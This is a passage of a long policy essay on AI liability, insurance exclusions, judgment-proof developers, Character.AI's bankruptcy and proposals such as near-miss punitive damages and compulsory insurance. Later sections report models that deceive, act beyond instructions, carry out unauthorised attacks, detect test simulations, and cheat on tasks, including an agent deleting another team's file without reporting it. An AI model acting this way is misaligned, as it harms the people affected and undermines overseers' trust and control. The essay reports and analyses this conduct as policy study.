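|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation | Yes |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | No |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | Yes |

Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to state regulators to exclude AI, mostly with these forms, and that the regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Not all of the groups have started using the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the option but has no current plans to use it. Jergler quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, as saying that nobody yet knows how broad insurers' exclusions will be. That will become clearer as companies renew their policies.

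By November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. But that September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. The industry calls this "silent" cover. The company believes it has insurance, but the insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and after someone dies they may have to go to court to settle whether the policy covers the death.

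So a death caused by generative AI may still fall within an ordinary general liability policy, unless the insurer has added one of the two forms that exclude bodily injury. Because those forms apply only to generative AI, the exclusion might apply to a triage tool built on a language model, but probably not to one that only calculates a risk score. Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley's proposed form would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a hospital could lose its cover because a family's complaint mentioned AI, even if a nurse made the mistake. Verisk is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

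### Who will insure AI?

A few insurers, however, do offer cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. Armilla offers up to $25m of cover for losses such as those from inaccurate answers, and AIUC offers up to $50m. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its insurance products in June 2026. The specialist policies Allen describes mainly cover financial losses, such as those from poor performance, copyright claims or regulatory breaches.

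AIUC comes closest to Ben-Shahar and Logue's idea of an insurer as regulator. Its customers must meet AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and outside testers check them every quarter. A developer that fails could lose its insurance before anyone sues it. But AIUC helps set the test, and if it competes for customers as cyber insurers did, it may be tempted to make the test easier.

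The largest limits on specialist policies are small compared with what the leading developers might owe. In the triage example, ten awards of $5m would use up AIUC's $50m limit in one year. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300m of cover for AI risks, which Allen compares with claims worth billions. A developer in that position would bear most of a large loss itself, so moral hazard may be a smaller problem for OpenAI than for a start-up whose policy covers every claim it is likely to face.

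Insurers also have few past claims from which to calculate a premium, and the losses vary too widely for an average to be much use. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay one customer about C$812 over its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright case.

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright dominate the record, and companies that merely use AI hardly appear. The record also leaves out deaths that nobody traced to AI, and the woman's death might have been one of them. An insurer that relied on this record might therefore conclude that a hospital's triage tool was almost harmless.

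Deployers may bear more of the risk than the lawsuits suggest. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that companies using other firms' AI tools bear most of the risk. Contracts are one reason. An insurer that pays a hospital's claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, but OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a hospital had paid OpenAI $100,000 in that period for the model behind its triage tool, and a fault in the model caused a death. The hospital's insurer might pay $5m and recover only $100,000 from OpenAI.

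### Does the retreat make AI safer?

Insurers' reluctance may simply mean that they can't price the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, argues that AI changes too quickly for past claims to predict future ones. It also notes that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. One faulty update could therefore cause thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most customers having no accident in a given year.

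That is a good reason to exclude a failure that affects thousands of customers at once, but it is a weak reason to exclude every death. Insurers already cover individual deaths from medical errors and car crashes, and a single death involving a chatbot need not cost more. They could exclude only losses with a common cause, but they would then have to prove that the same fault caused many separate deaths.

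The more hopeful interpretation is that insurers are slowing dangerous uses of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that companies without insurance will want stronger safety standards so that insurers will return. Allen worries about the same pressure because he argues that many businesses would treat an activity they couldn't insure as almost illegal, even if it did more good than harm.

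So far, insurance exclusions seem to have done little to slow companies' use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that about 60% of business leaders say they have slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Yet business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Lucas adds that most brokers' clients haven't checked whether they have cover, and companies that don't know about an exclusion won't become more careful because of it.

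An exclusion removes moral hazard if the company knows about it and can pay damages. It puts the triage developer back in the first row of the table, where it pays for the rechecks because it will bear the cost of the deaths. This works for large developers but much less well for a start-up with few assets, because the start-up can't pay for the deaths and no insurer has a reason to inspect its tool. An exclusion also treats careful and careless companies alike, while a premium tied to safety would reward the careful ones.

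Abraham, who is sceptical of insurers as regulators, is not very worried about the retreat. According to Allen, he and the law professor Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber risks. Such a market may well develop, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and, on Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence, did little to improve security even then.

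### Allen's proposals

Allen wants governments to help insurers return and set better conditions when they do. His most useful proposal is a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously, as American pilots report near misses. The law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The database could supply the pooled hospital records that triage tools now lack.

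He would also protect the reports from use in lawsuits. Companies would then have less reason to investigate through lawyers and write nothing down, as they do after cyber breaches. But the woman's family may need that evidence to prove its case. A law could protect the report while leaving the underlying patient records and test results open to the family, which would keep most of the benefit for both sides.

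A second proposal is for federal and state officials to agree on narrower exclusions before the current wording becomes standard, and to set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, imposed a similar requirement for cyber risks in 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but hospitals would find out before a patient died. Allen also proposes preparing a federal backstop for catastrophes too large for private insurers to cover.

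Finally, Allen wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers could base premiums on the results without inspecting every model themselves. Connecticut will begin a voluntary trial in July 2027, and courts there will be able to take a successful check into account. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored his paper.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers. Banks similarly shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Allen replies that the state would license the checkers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a checker that depended on developers' fees would still have a reason to be lenient. An insurer would have more reason to demand a strict check, because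 it would lose money on claims if it relied on a lenient one.

A proposed law in Ohio would create a larger problem. If a system passed the check, courts would presume that its developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the check covered. A family could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the checker or hiding a danger discovered later. Suppose the triage tool passed and the developer then learned of a cheap improvement that the standard didn't require. If the developer had told the checker everything, it would probably owe nothing for the deaths the improvement could have prevented. It would then have as little financial reason to make the improvement as a developer with full insurance and a flat premium.

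## What happens when the harm is more than a company can pay?

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. It can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to worry about harm beyond that amount.

Suppose a company worth $1bn runs an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $50bn of harm. The expected harm is $500m a year. But the company can lose only $1bn, so it expects to pay 1% of that, or $10m a year. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $490m.

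The company will therefore reject precautions that are worth taking. Extra testing that costs $40m a year and halves the risk would prevent $250m of expected harm but save the company only $5m. The company would also keep running an agent that earned it $20m a year, even though the agent's expected harm is 25 times as large. Multiplying the damages doesn't help, because a company with $1bn pays the same whether it owes $50bn or $100bn.

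Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and found that the problem is somewhat less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the testing cost only $8m. Under strict liability, testing would save the company only $5m in liability, so it wouldn't test. Under negligence, testing would free it from liability if the court accepted that as reasonable care. It would then save the full $10m, so it would test. If testing cost $40m, neither rule would give the company enough reason to test.

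### One death or four thousand

Most large developers could easily pay for a single death. Even the $243m verdict in *Benavides* was a tiny fraction of Tesla's value. But for a start-up that sells triage software and has $2m in the bank, one death valued at $13m would cost more than six times what it owns.

The problem becomes much worse when many people die at once. Suppose the $1bn company's triage tool has two faults. One kills 20 patients a year in unrelated incidents. The other creates a one-in-200 chance each year that a bad update will reach every hospital and kill 4,000 people. Each fault kills an average of 20 people a year, which at $13m per life is $260m of expected harm a year.

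If the company owed full compensation for every death, it would expect to pay $260m a year for the scattered deaths, which it could do as long as its sales kept up. It would expect to pay only $5m a year for the disaster, because it would run out of money after paying for about 77 of the 4,000 deaths. It would therefore spend up to 52 times as much to remove the fault that causes scattered deaths as the one that causes the disaster. It could save money by replacing tools tuned separately for each hospital with one central model that made fewer ordinary mistakes but could fail everywhere on the same day.

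Very valuable developers have this problem too. Most of the value of a company valued at $500bn comes from investors' hope of future sales. Much of that value would disappear as soon as a disaster killed 4,000 people, so the company might be unable to pay for the deaths.

### Limited liability, subsidiaries and bankruptcy

Limited liability means shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. It lets companies raise money from strangers who have no control over what the company does. It also means the owners of the $1bn company keep their other wealth while $49bn of harm goes uncompensated. Courts can sometimes make owners pay, but usually only if the owners used the company for fraud or didn't treat it as separate from themselves.

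A large group can reduce its exposure further by putting its most dangerous product in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary has $50m in assets, the group expects to lose $500,000 a year from the agent instead of $10m, and it can still collect the profits.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this protection. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel estimated in a 2021 study that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5% to 9%. They attributed the increase to lower spending on pollution control, not to higher production. The effect was modest, perhaps because environmental regulators were also watching those plants.

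Bankruptcy law determines how a company's remaining assets are divided. In America, most lawsuits against a company stop when it files for bankruptcy. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid from those assets first, while bereaved families usually share the remainder with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

Even a rich company may try to use bankruptcy. In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its talcum powder claims into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court threw the case out because the parent had promised the subsidiary so much money that the subsidiary wasn't in financial distress. Judges rejected two more attempts, the last in March 2025. A company that promised its subsidiary less money might avoid the appeals court's objection, but creditors could then try to undo the transfer as fraudulent.

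### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and other families. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

The lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company would have been in serious trouble without them. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company admits this in its filings. The chief executive's figures, which Bot Mutiny takes from Koebler's article, strongly support this. Between January and August 2026, the company spent $56.1m on computing and $19.7m on staff, or about $9.5m a month. Its revenue had never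 exceeded $5.3m a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4m even in its best month, before legal costs.

The indirect effects of the lawsuits are harder to measure. Koebler points out that other AI companies also lose money but keep raising more, and the deaths may have discouraged investors from rescuing this one. It also lost users by banning open-ended chats for under-18s.

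Character.AI once had access to much more money. In 2024, only weeks before Garcia sued, its founders returned to Google as part of a $2.7bn deal, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Press reports at the time said that much of this money went to buying out investors. Families who sue later generally can't recover money already paid to shareholders, though nobody has shown that the deal was meant to avoid claims. By October 2026 the company had $50m to $100m in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story. It also had more than $50m of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

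The families who settled are in the best position. Google joined the settlement, so the families did not have to depend on Character.AI alone. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Garcia's case ended in October 2026 after the settlement. The terms are confidential, so it isn't publicly known whether the families had received all their money before the bankruptcy filing. If Character.AI still owed them anything, they would probably have to claim it as unsecured creditors.

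Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A family that has not yet sued over an earlier death would be worse off, because it would usually have to seek a share of the sale proceeds instead of suing the new owner.

Those proceeds are small. A buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid just over $32m for the chatbot platform, and Disney bid $20m for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. A verdict as large as the one in *Benavides* would be more than four times the two bids combined.

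A company that buys a bankrupt business can sometimes still be sued over old claims. General Motors sold its business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy, free of most past claims. But in 2016 a federal appeals court let people sue the new company over faulty ignition switches, because the old one knew or should have known about the defect and had not warned them before the sale. A family that discovers troubling transcripts after Character.AI's sale might try the same argument.

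The bankruptcy could also undo some of the company's safety changes. In October a coalition of states warned the court that the limits on under-18s were voluntary and that a buyer could remove them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states wanted any buyer to accept age checks and safeguards for users in crisis. They later asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. Conditions like these may lower the sale price, so protecting future users could leave less money for people the company has already harmed.

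The company says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts to Smirks and Pangs, which has promised to maintain its safety standards. Smirks and Pangs will be liable for deaths it causes after the sale. But Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that a venture fund set up Smirks and Pangs in November 2026 to make the purchase. If it owns only the platform, it could be judgment-proof too. State regulators may then have more influence over it than families do, because regulators can ask a court to order changes as well as damages.

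### Weil's proposal

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the most developed proposal for making a company pay for a disaster before it happens. The proposal combines strict liability, a new kind of punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

Courts would first treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and apply strict liability. Under the leading guidance for judges, such an activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks advanced AI meets this requirement because developers can't yet reliably predict or control what it will do. The activity must also be uncommon. Chatbot use is too common to qualify, but a court could define the activity as training the most capable models, which only a few companies do.

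Strict liability would help victims of small accidents win their cases, but it can't make a company pay $50bn it doesn't have. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are modest accidents that could have been catastrophic. Plaintiffs would not have to prove malice or recklessness. The award would reflect the risk of harm too large to insure or to collect damages for after a real catastrophe.

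In the example, the uncollectable part is $490m a year. Suppose the agent also causes an average of one small accident a year, for the same reason that it poses the larger danger. If a court added $490m to the damages for each small accident, the company's expected bill for the larger danger would rise to the full $500m. If the $40m of testing halved both risks, it would save the company $250m, so the company would pay for it.

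But suppose the small accidents happen only once every ten years. The court would have to add $4.9bn to each award, which the company couldn't pay either. This is why Weil's plan also needs insurance. Developers would have to buy liability cover before training or deploying a dangerous system, and the amount of cover required would rise with the system's capabilities. An insurer that expected to pay the punitive damages would charge a careless developer more or block the project by refusing cover. States such as California would first have to let insurers pay punitive damages.

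### Objections to charging for near misses

A disaster might come without a smaller accident to warn of it. For example, a capable system might behave well in every small task and fail only when it had enough access to do enormous damage. Weil replies that the smaller accident doesn't have to happen, because a developer will take care if it expects to pay heavily for one. He is right, but only if the developer thinks such an accident is reasonably likely. Weil accepts that his approach does little about dangers with no smaller version, and that these would need other policies.

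Developers might also prevent only the small accidents. If an agent briefly took a hospital's network offline, its developer could block it from hospital networks without finding out why it broke in. Weil proposes setting the largest awards for accidents that share a cause with a potential catastrophe, so that developers save less by fixing only the symptom. The court would have to understand an accident's cause well enough to judge whether it could also lead to a catastrophe.

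Near-miss damages would also give developers a much stronger reason to hide small accidents. Someone who had lost $5m could demand $100m to settle quietly, and both sides would prefer that to a trial at which the jury might add $490m. Regulators would then learn nothing from the near miss. Requiring developers to report such accidents would reduce this danger, but current transparency laws would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' earlier break-ins.

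Juries would also struggle to estimate the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. A jury that believed the specialists would award about eight times as much as one that believed the superforecasters. As Weil argued about damages generally, mistakes matter less if they are not biased in one direction. But there may be too few near-miss cases for errors to cancel out, and jurors who have just heard about an accident may well exaggerate the danger.

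The Constitution may be the hardest obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. If the small accident did $5m of harm, that suggests a limit of about $45m, less than a tenth of what Weil's method requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case.

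An older decision, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld $10m in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. Damages would probably have a better chance of being upheld if a statute set out the formula in advance than if a jury acted alone, because the Court has worried about companies facing penalties they had no warning of.

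### Compulsory insurance

A government could require insurance without adopting Weil's punitive damages. The table uses the earlier example of an agent with a 1% chance of causing $50bn of harm, on the assumption that premiums equal expected claims and fall as soon as the risk does.

| Arrangement | Most that victims could collect | Company's expected yearly cost | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
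|---|---|---|---|
| Agent held in a $50m subsidiary | $50m | $0.5m | $0.25m |
| No insurance | $1bn | $10m | $5m |
| $10bn of insurance | $11bn | $110m | $55m |
| $50bn of insurance | $50bn | $500m | $250m |

The insurance can be useful even if it covers only part of the disaster. With $10bn of cover, the company would pay for the $40m of testing, but not for a precaution that cost $100m. Trout's proposed minimum of about $2bn would not be enough here, because victims could then collect $3bn and halving the risk would save the company only $15m, less than the testing costs.

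Texas provides some evidence that such requirements work. In the early 2000s the state began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds or other financial guarantees for environmental damage. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that small producers' environmental records improved substantially afterward. Some small producers left the industry, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. A similar rule for medical AI would drive out some very small start-ups, including a few with good tools.

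However, the risks of advanced AI are much harder to price than those of an oil well. If insurers charged every developer the same, compulsory insurance would pay victims but would not reward a developer for spending the $40m on testing. If insurers refused to cover advanced AI, the requirement would amount to a ban on it.

### How nuclear operators share the cost

America faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents and companies would not build reactors without protection. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which it extended in 2024 until 2065.

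Under the current rules, each large nuclear power site must carry $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166m per reactor, paid at no more than about $25m a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16bn. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims. Operators also give up many legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

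The second layer makes each owner pay for the others' mistakes, which gives owners a reason to watch one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects plants and gives them ratings that affect the price of their property insurance. The owners probably also feared that another accident would turn the public against every reactor. Insurers paid the claims and costs from Three Mile Island, about $71m, so no accident has yet required owners to pay under the second layer.

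The scheme's main weakness is its $16bn cap. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the Japanese operator Tepco paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, or well over $60bn. Compensation for an American accident on that scale would be several times the cap. Japan put no cap on Tepco's liability, but Tepco couldn't afford the bill, so the government lent it money and took control of the company.

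Trout's plan for compulsory AI insurance would also make leading developers' liability for catastrophes strict but limited. Sharing the cost would be harder than it is for reactors, because only a few companies train the most capable models. If five developers each promised $5bn, victims could collect the full $25bn only if all five could still pay after a disaster that might have destroyed confidence in the whole industry. Price–Anderson also relies on a federal regulator that licenses every reactor, and America has no equivalent for AI models.

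### Compensation funds and rules in advance

A compensation fund can pay victims even if the company responsible has disappeared. After the ignition-switch scandal, General Motors paid for a fund that accepted claims for 124 deaths and offered at least $1m for each. Victims did not have to prove fault, but those who accepted the money gave up their right to sue. GM could afford this, but a fund for AI disasters would have to collect money beforehand, perhaps through a levy on developers, like the tax on each dose that finances the American vaccine fund.

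A flat levy has the same weakness as a flat insurance premium, because a developer that halves its risk still pays as much as before. A levy that rose with a model's capabilities would at least discourage companies from training dangerous models they didn't need, but it would not reward them for making dangerous models safer.

Rules that apply before any harm occurs avoid the judgment-proof problem because a company has to comply whether or not it could pay for the harm. A regulator could require the $40m of testing as a condition of release, or require developers to hold more capital, as banks must. In a 1984 article, Shavell named companies' inability to pay as one of the main reasons to regulate safety instead of relying on lawsuits. The regulator would still have to find out that the testing halves the risk, and the developer may be the only one who knows that.

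## Does liability do more than alignment work, voluntary pledges or regulation?

Liability gives a developer a reason to make its system safer, but the developer also needs alignment research to show it how. Suppose the triage developer had to pay in full for every death, but nobody knew how to train a model that reliably spots rare conditions. It could hire doctors to check the rankings, limit the tool to simple cases or withdraw it. These steps would save lives but wouldn't improve the model. Suppose instead that researchers had published a reliable training method that cost $20m a year to use, and nobody ever sued. A conscientious developer might pay for it, but a rival that didn't could charge hospitals less, and few hospitals could tell which tool was safer.

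The prospect of damages can also lead companies to look for safety methods that don't exist yet. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this an important advantage over rules, because officials can make a company adopt a known safety practice but can't easily make it discover a new one. He thinks only strict liability gives companies this incentive. Under negligence, courts don't ask whether a careful driver's trip was worth the risk. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, similarly expects them to ask only whether AI developers used established alignment techniques, not whether they should have built the system.

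But a developer can't easily charge its rivals for what its research teaches them. If a project costs $50m and would save each of five developers $20m in damages, it is worth $100m to them together, yet none would pay for it alone. With liability alone, developers would therefore fund too little of the research that makes safer systems possible. Weil accepts this and suggests prizes, subsidies and government research.

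### What companies do without a court order

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In August OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

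No court ordered either decision, and shelving the model probably cost OpenAI some business. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI was already under legal pressure, since Florida and dozens of families had sued it and senators wanted new liability laws after the Hugging Face incident. The decision shows that a developer can act before it loses a case, but not that it would do so if nobody could sue. It also shows why liability needs alignment work, since OpenAI could not have held the model back for being deceptive without a test for deception.

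Jackson gives OpenAI credit but thinks no private company should make this decision. He points out that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had just reported on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to detect the simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret.

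Comparisons between companies are less encouraging. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

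These four companies face much the same American tort law, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Technical work evidently makes a big difference, and some companies release models without enough of it. A company's attitude to safety can't explain all of the variation, though, because Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The lawsuits over deaths also can't explain why Anthropic did so well, since families have mainly sued other companies.

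In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the concern that a model that cheats on office tasks may also cheat when more is at stake, though it won't necessarily kill anyone. InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved worse in other ways. If a developer rewarded a triage tool for shortening the average wait, the tool might learn to put the quickest cases first, making a patient with a torn aorta wait longer.

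Independent tests like these could also make liability more effective. Most public safety data comes from the developers, as InternetUA notes. An outside comparison could help a hospital avoid the worst tools, and a bereaved family could cite a rival's low error rate as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

### Promises to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dealt with how a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a faster one. He called for a global slowdown and said Anthropic would take some steps by itself. Altman and Musk said they agreed, according to Talking Points Memo. The essay also suggested that the US government would have to help coordinate safety standards and make them legally binding, according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

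At the end of September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other AI executives signed an agreement at the White House to establish voluntary standards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). OpenAI has also promised to develop standards with other leading developers "with or without government support". Two weeks after the signing, Meta said its newest model had reached the level of the most capable models. A slowdown gives a company in Meta's position a chance to catch up.

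Liability doesn't depend on rivals' agreement, because a state that made developers pay for deaths would apply the same rule to every company doing business there, including those that had made no pledge. Weil concedes that liability would have much less effect on a developer in a country whose courts won't enforce American judgments.

The White House pact may also be less voluntary than it looks. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports a strong implication that companies refusing the administration's requests would face restrictions on releasing their products. In October the White House went further and ordered leading developers to disclose all known incidents of AI agents acting out of control.

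Courts can also give voluntary pledges some force. The eight states suing OpenAI already cite a research pledge that they say the company broke. If most developers adopt a safety standard, a court will treat a company's failure to follow it as strong evidence of negligence. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less, or to promise only what it already does. OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, but it can drop those more easily than the practices the law does require.

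### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's 1984 article set out four factors for choosing between liability and regulation:

- **Knowledge.** If the company understands the risk better than officials do, liability lets it decide which precautions are worthwhile.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation is more useful if the company could be judgment-proof.
- **Escape from suit.** Regulation is also more useful if victims often don't notice the harm, can't prove its cause or don't sue.
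- **Administrative cost.** Courts have no work to do until someone sues, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

The table applies these factors to three familiar products and to a frontier model.

| Use | Who knows more about the risk? | Can the company pay? | Could it escape a suit? | Which is cheaper to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage tool | The developer has the tests and hospitals see the results, but neither has both | A start-up may not | Often, because the deaths look natural | Probably regulation, since one review covers every hospital |
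| Driverless car | The company | Usually | Rarely | Liability, while serious crashes are rare |
| Companion chatbot | The company, which has the transcripts | Not always, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed | Often, because the cause of a suicide is hard to prove | Regulation for simple rules, such as age checks |
| Frontier model | The developer, though it may not know enough | Not for a catastrophe | Sometimes, if nobody can trace an agent | Regulation may be, because there are so few developers |

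Of AI products, driverless cars are the best suited to liability. Even so, California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of a crash, long before a court could have awarded damages. Shavell's list of factors for choosing between liability and regulation doesn't include speed.

The triage tool is nearly the opposite case. If its developer could pay for only half the harm and families sued over only half the deaths, the developer would bear about a quarter of the cost. A regulator could do the most good by requiring tests on rare conditions and making hospitals report outcomes. Families could then use the test results and reports in court, which would also strengthen liability.

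Legislators can require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users and can write rules for other obvious dangers, but they can't list every harmful thing a chatbot might say over several months. The company is better placed to find those replies in its transcripts, and the risk of paying damages gives it a reason to look.

The factors conflict most sharply for frontier models. Developers know far more than officials, which favours liability, but they couldn't pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. Shavell often recommends using both in such cases. Liability could cover a frontier model's ordinary accidents, and a regulator could require precautions against catastrophes.

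### Should tort law be the centre or the gap-filler?

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give tort law a secondary role for similar reasons. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They want tort law to fill the gap until America has such regulation, and then to push companies to do more than regulators require. They add that some harms, such as election interference, rarely give anyone grounds to sue.

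Another concern is that liability may not restrain overconfident companies. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and each estimates how much it might have to pay in damages. The one that most underestimates the danger will be the most eager to release its model. A rule requiring every developer to take the same precaution doesn't depend on how dangerous each developer thinks its model is.

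In his reply, Weil argues for relying mainly on liability. Governments can tax carbon because each tonne does roughly predictable damage, but nobody can measure the risk from each decision at an AI company. It is easier to trace a death to an AI system than to trace a storm to one factory's emissions, so he would charge companies for the harm instead. To write a sensible rule, a regulator also has to estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can at least examine an actual failure.

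In his later essay, Weil adds that under liability, legislators would not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. A developer that thought its model harmless would expect to pay little, and one that thought its model dangerous would be careful. But van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the first developer may be wrong. Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, which would require a company to also convince a more cautious insurer that its model is safe.

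The two sides agree more than they seem to. Weil would consider direct regulation of open models and government help against foreign hackers. Van der Merwe and colleagues think compulsory insurance is worth exploring, and would consider strict liability where carelessness is hard to prove. They disagree mainly about whether officials can write rules that work. Weil says nobody knows how to make a system of unlimited ability safe, so no rule short of a ban could guarantee safety. That is a good argument against relying on rules, but it also weakens his own case for liability, because a developer that doesn't know how to make a model safe can respond only by limiting or delaying it.

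Weil also defends reforms that America hasn't adopted, and most families suing today still have to prove a defect or carelessness. Even if his reforms would work better than regulation, existing tort law is closer to the gap-filler that van der Merwe and colleagues describe.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, would give courts a smaller role. He objects to leaving highly technical questions to whichever judges and jurors happen to hear a case, and he doubts that liability makes companies much safer. He would let contracts settle more disputes between companies and their customers, and would consider protecting developers that follow agreed standards.

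The research on malpractice gives his doubts some support. Different juries might also blame a chatbot company both for failing to end a conversation about suicide and for ending one, so its engineers wouldn't know which to design for. But the woman in the waiting room had no contract with the developer. And his objection to juries applies least to strict liability, the rule he likes least, because jurors would still have to decide what caused her death but not whether the developer had been careful.

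### Does the fear of lawsuits keep companies quiet?

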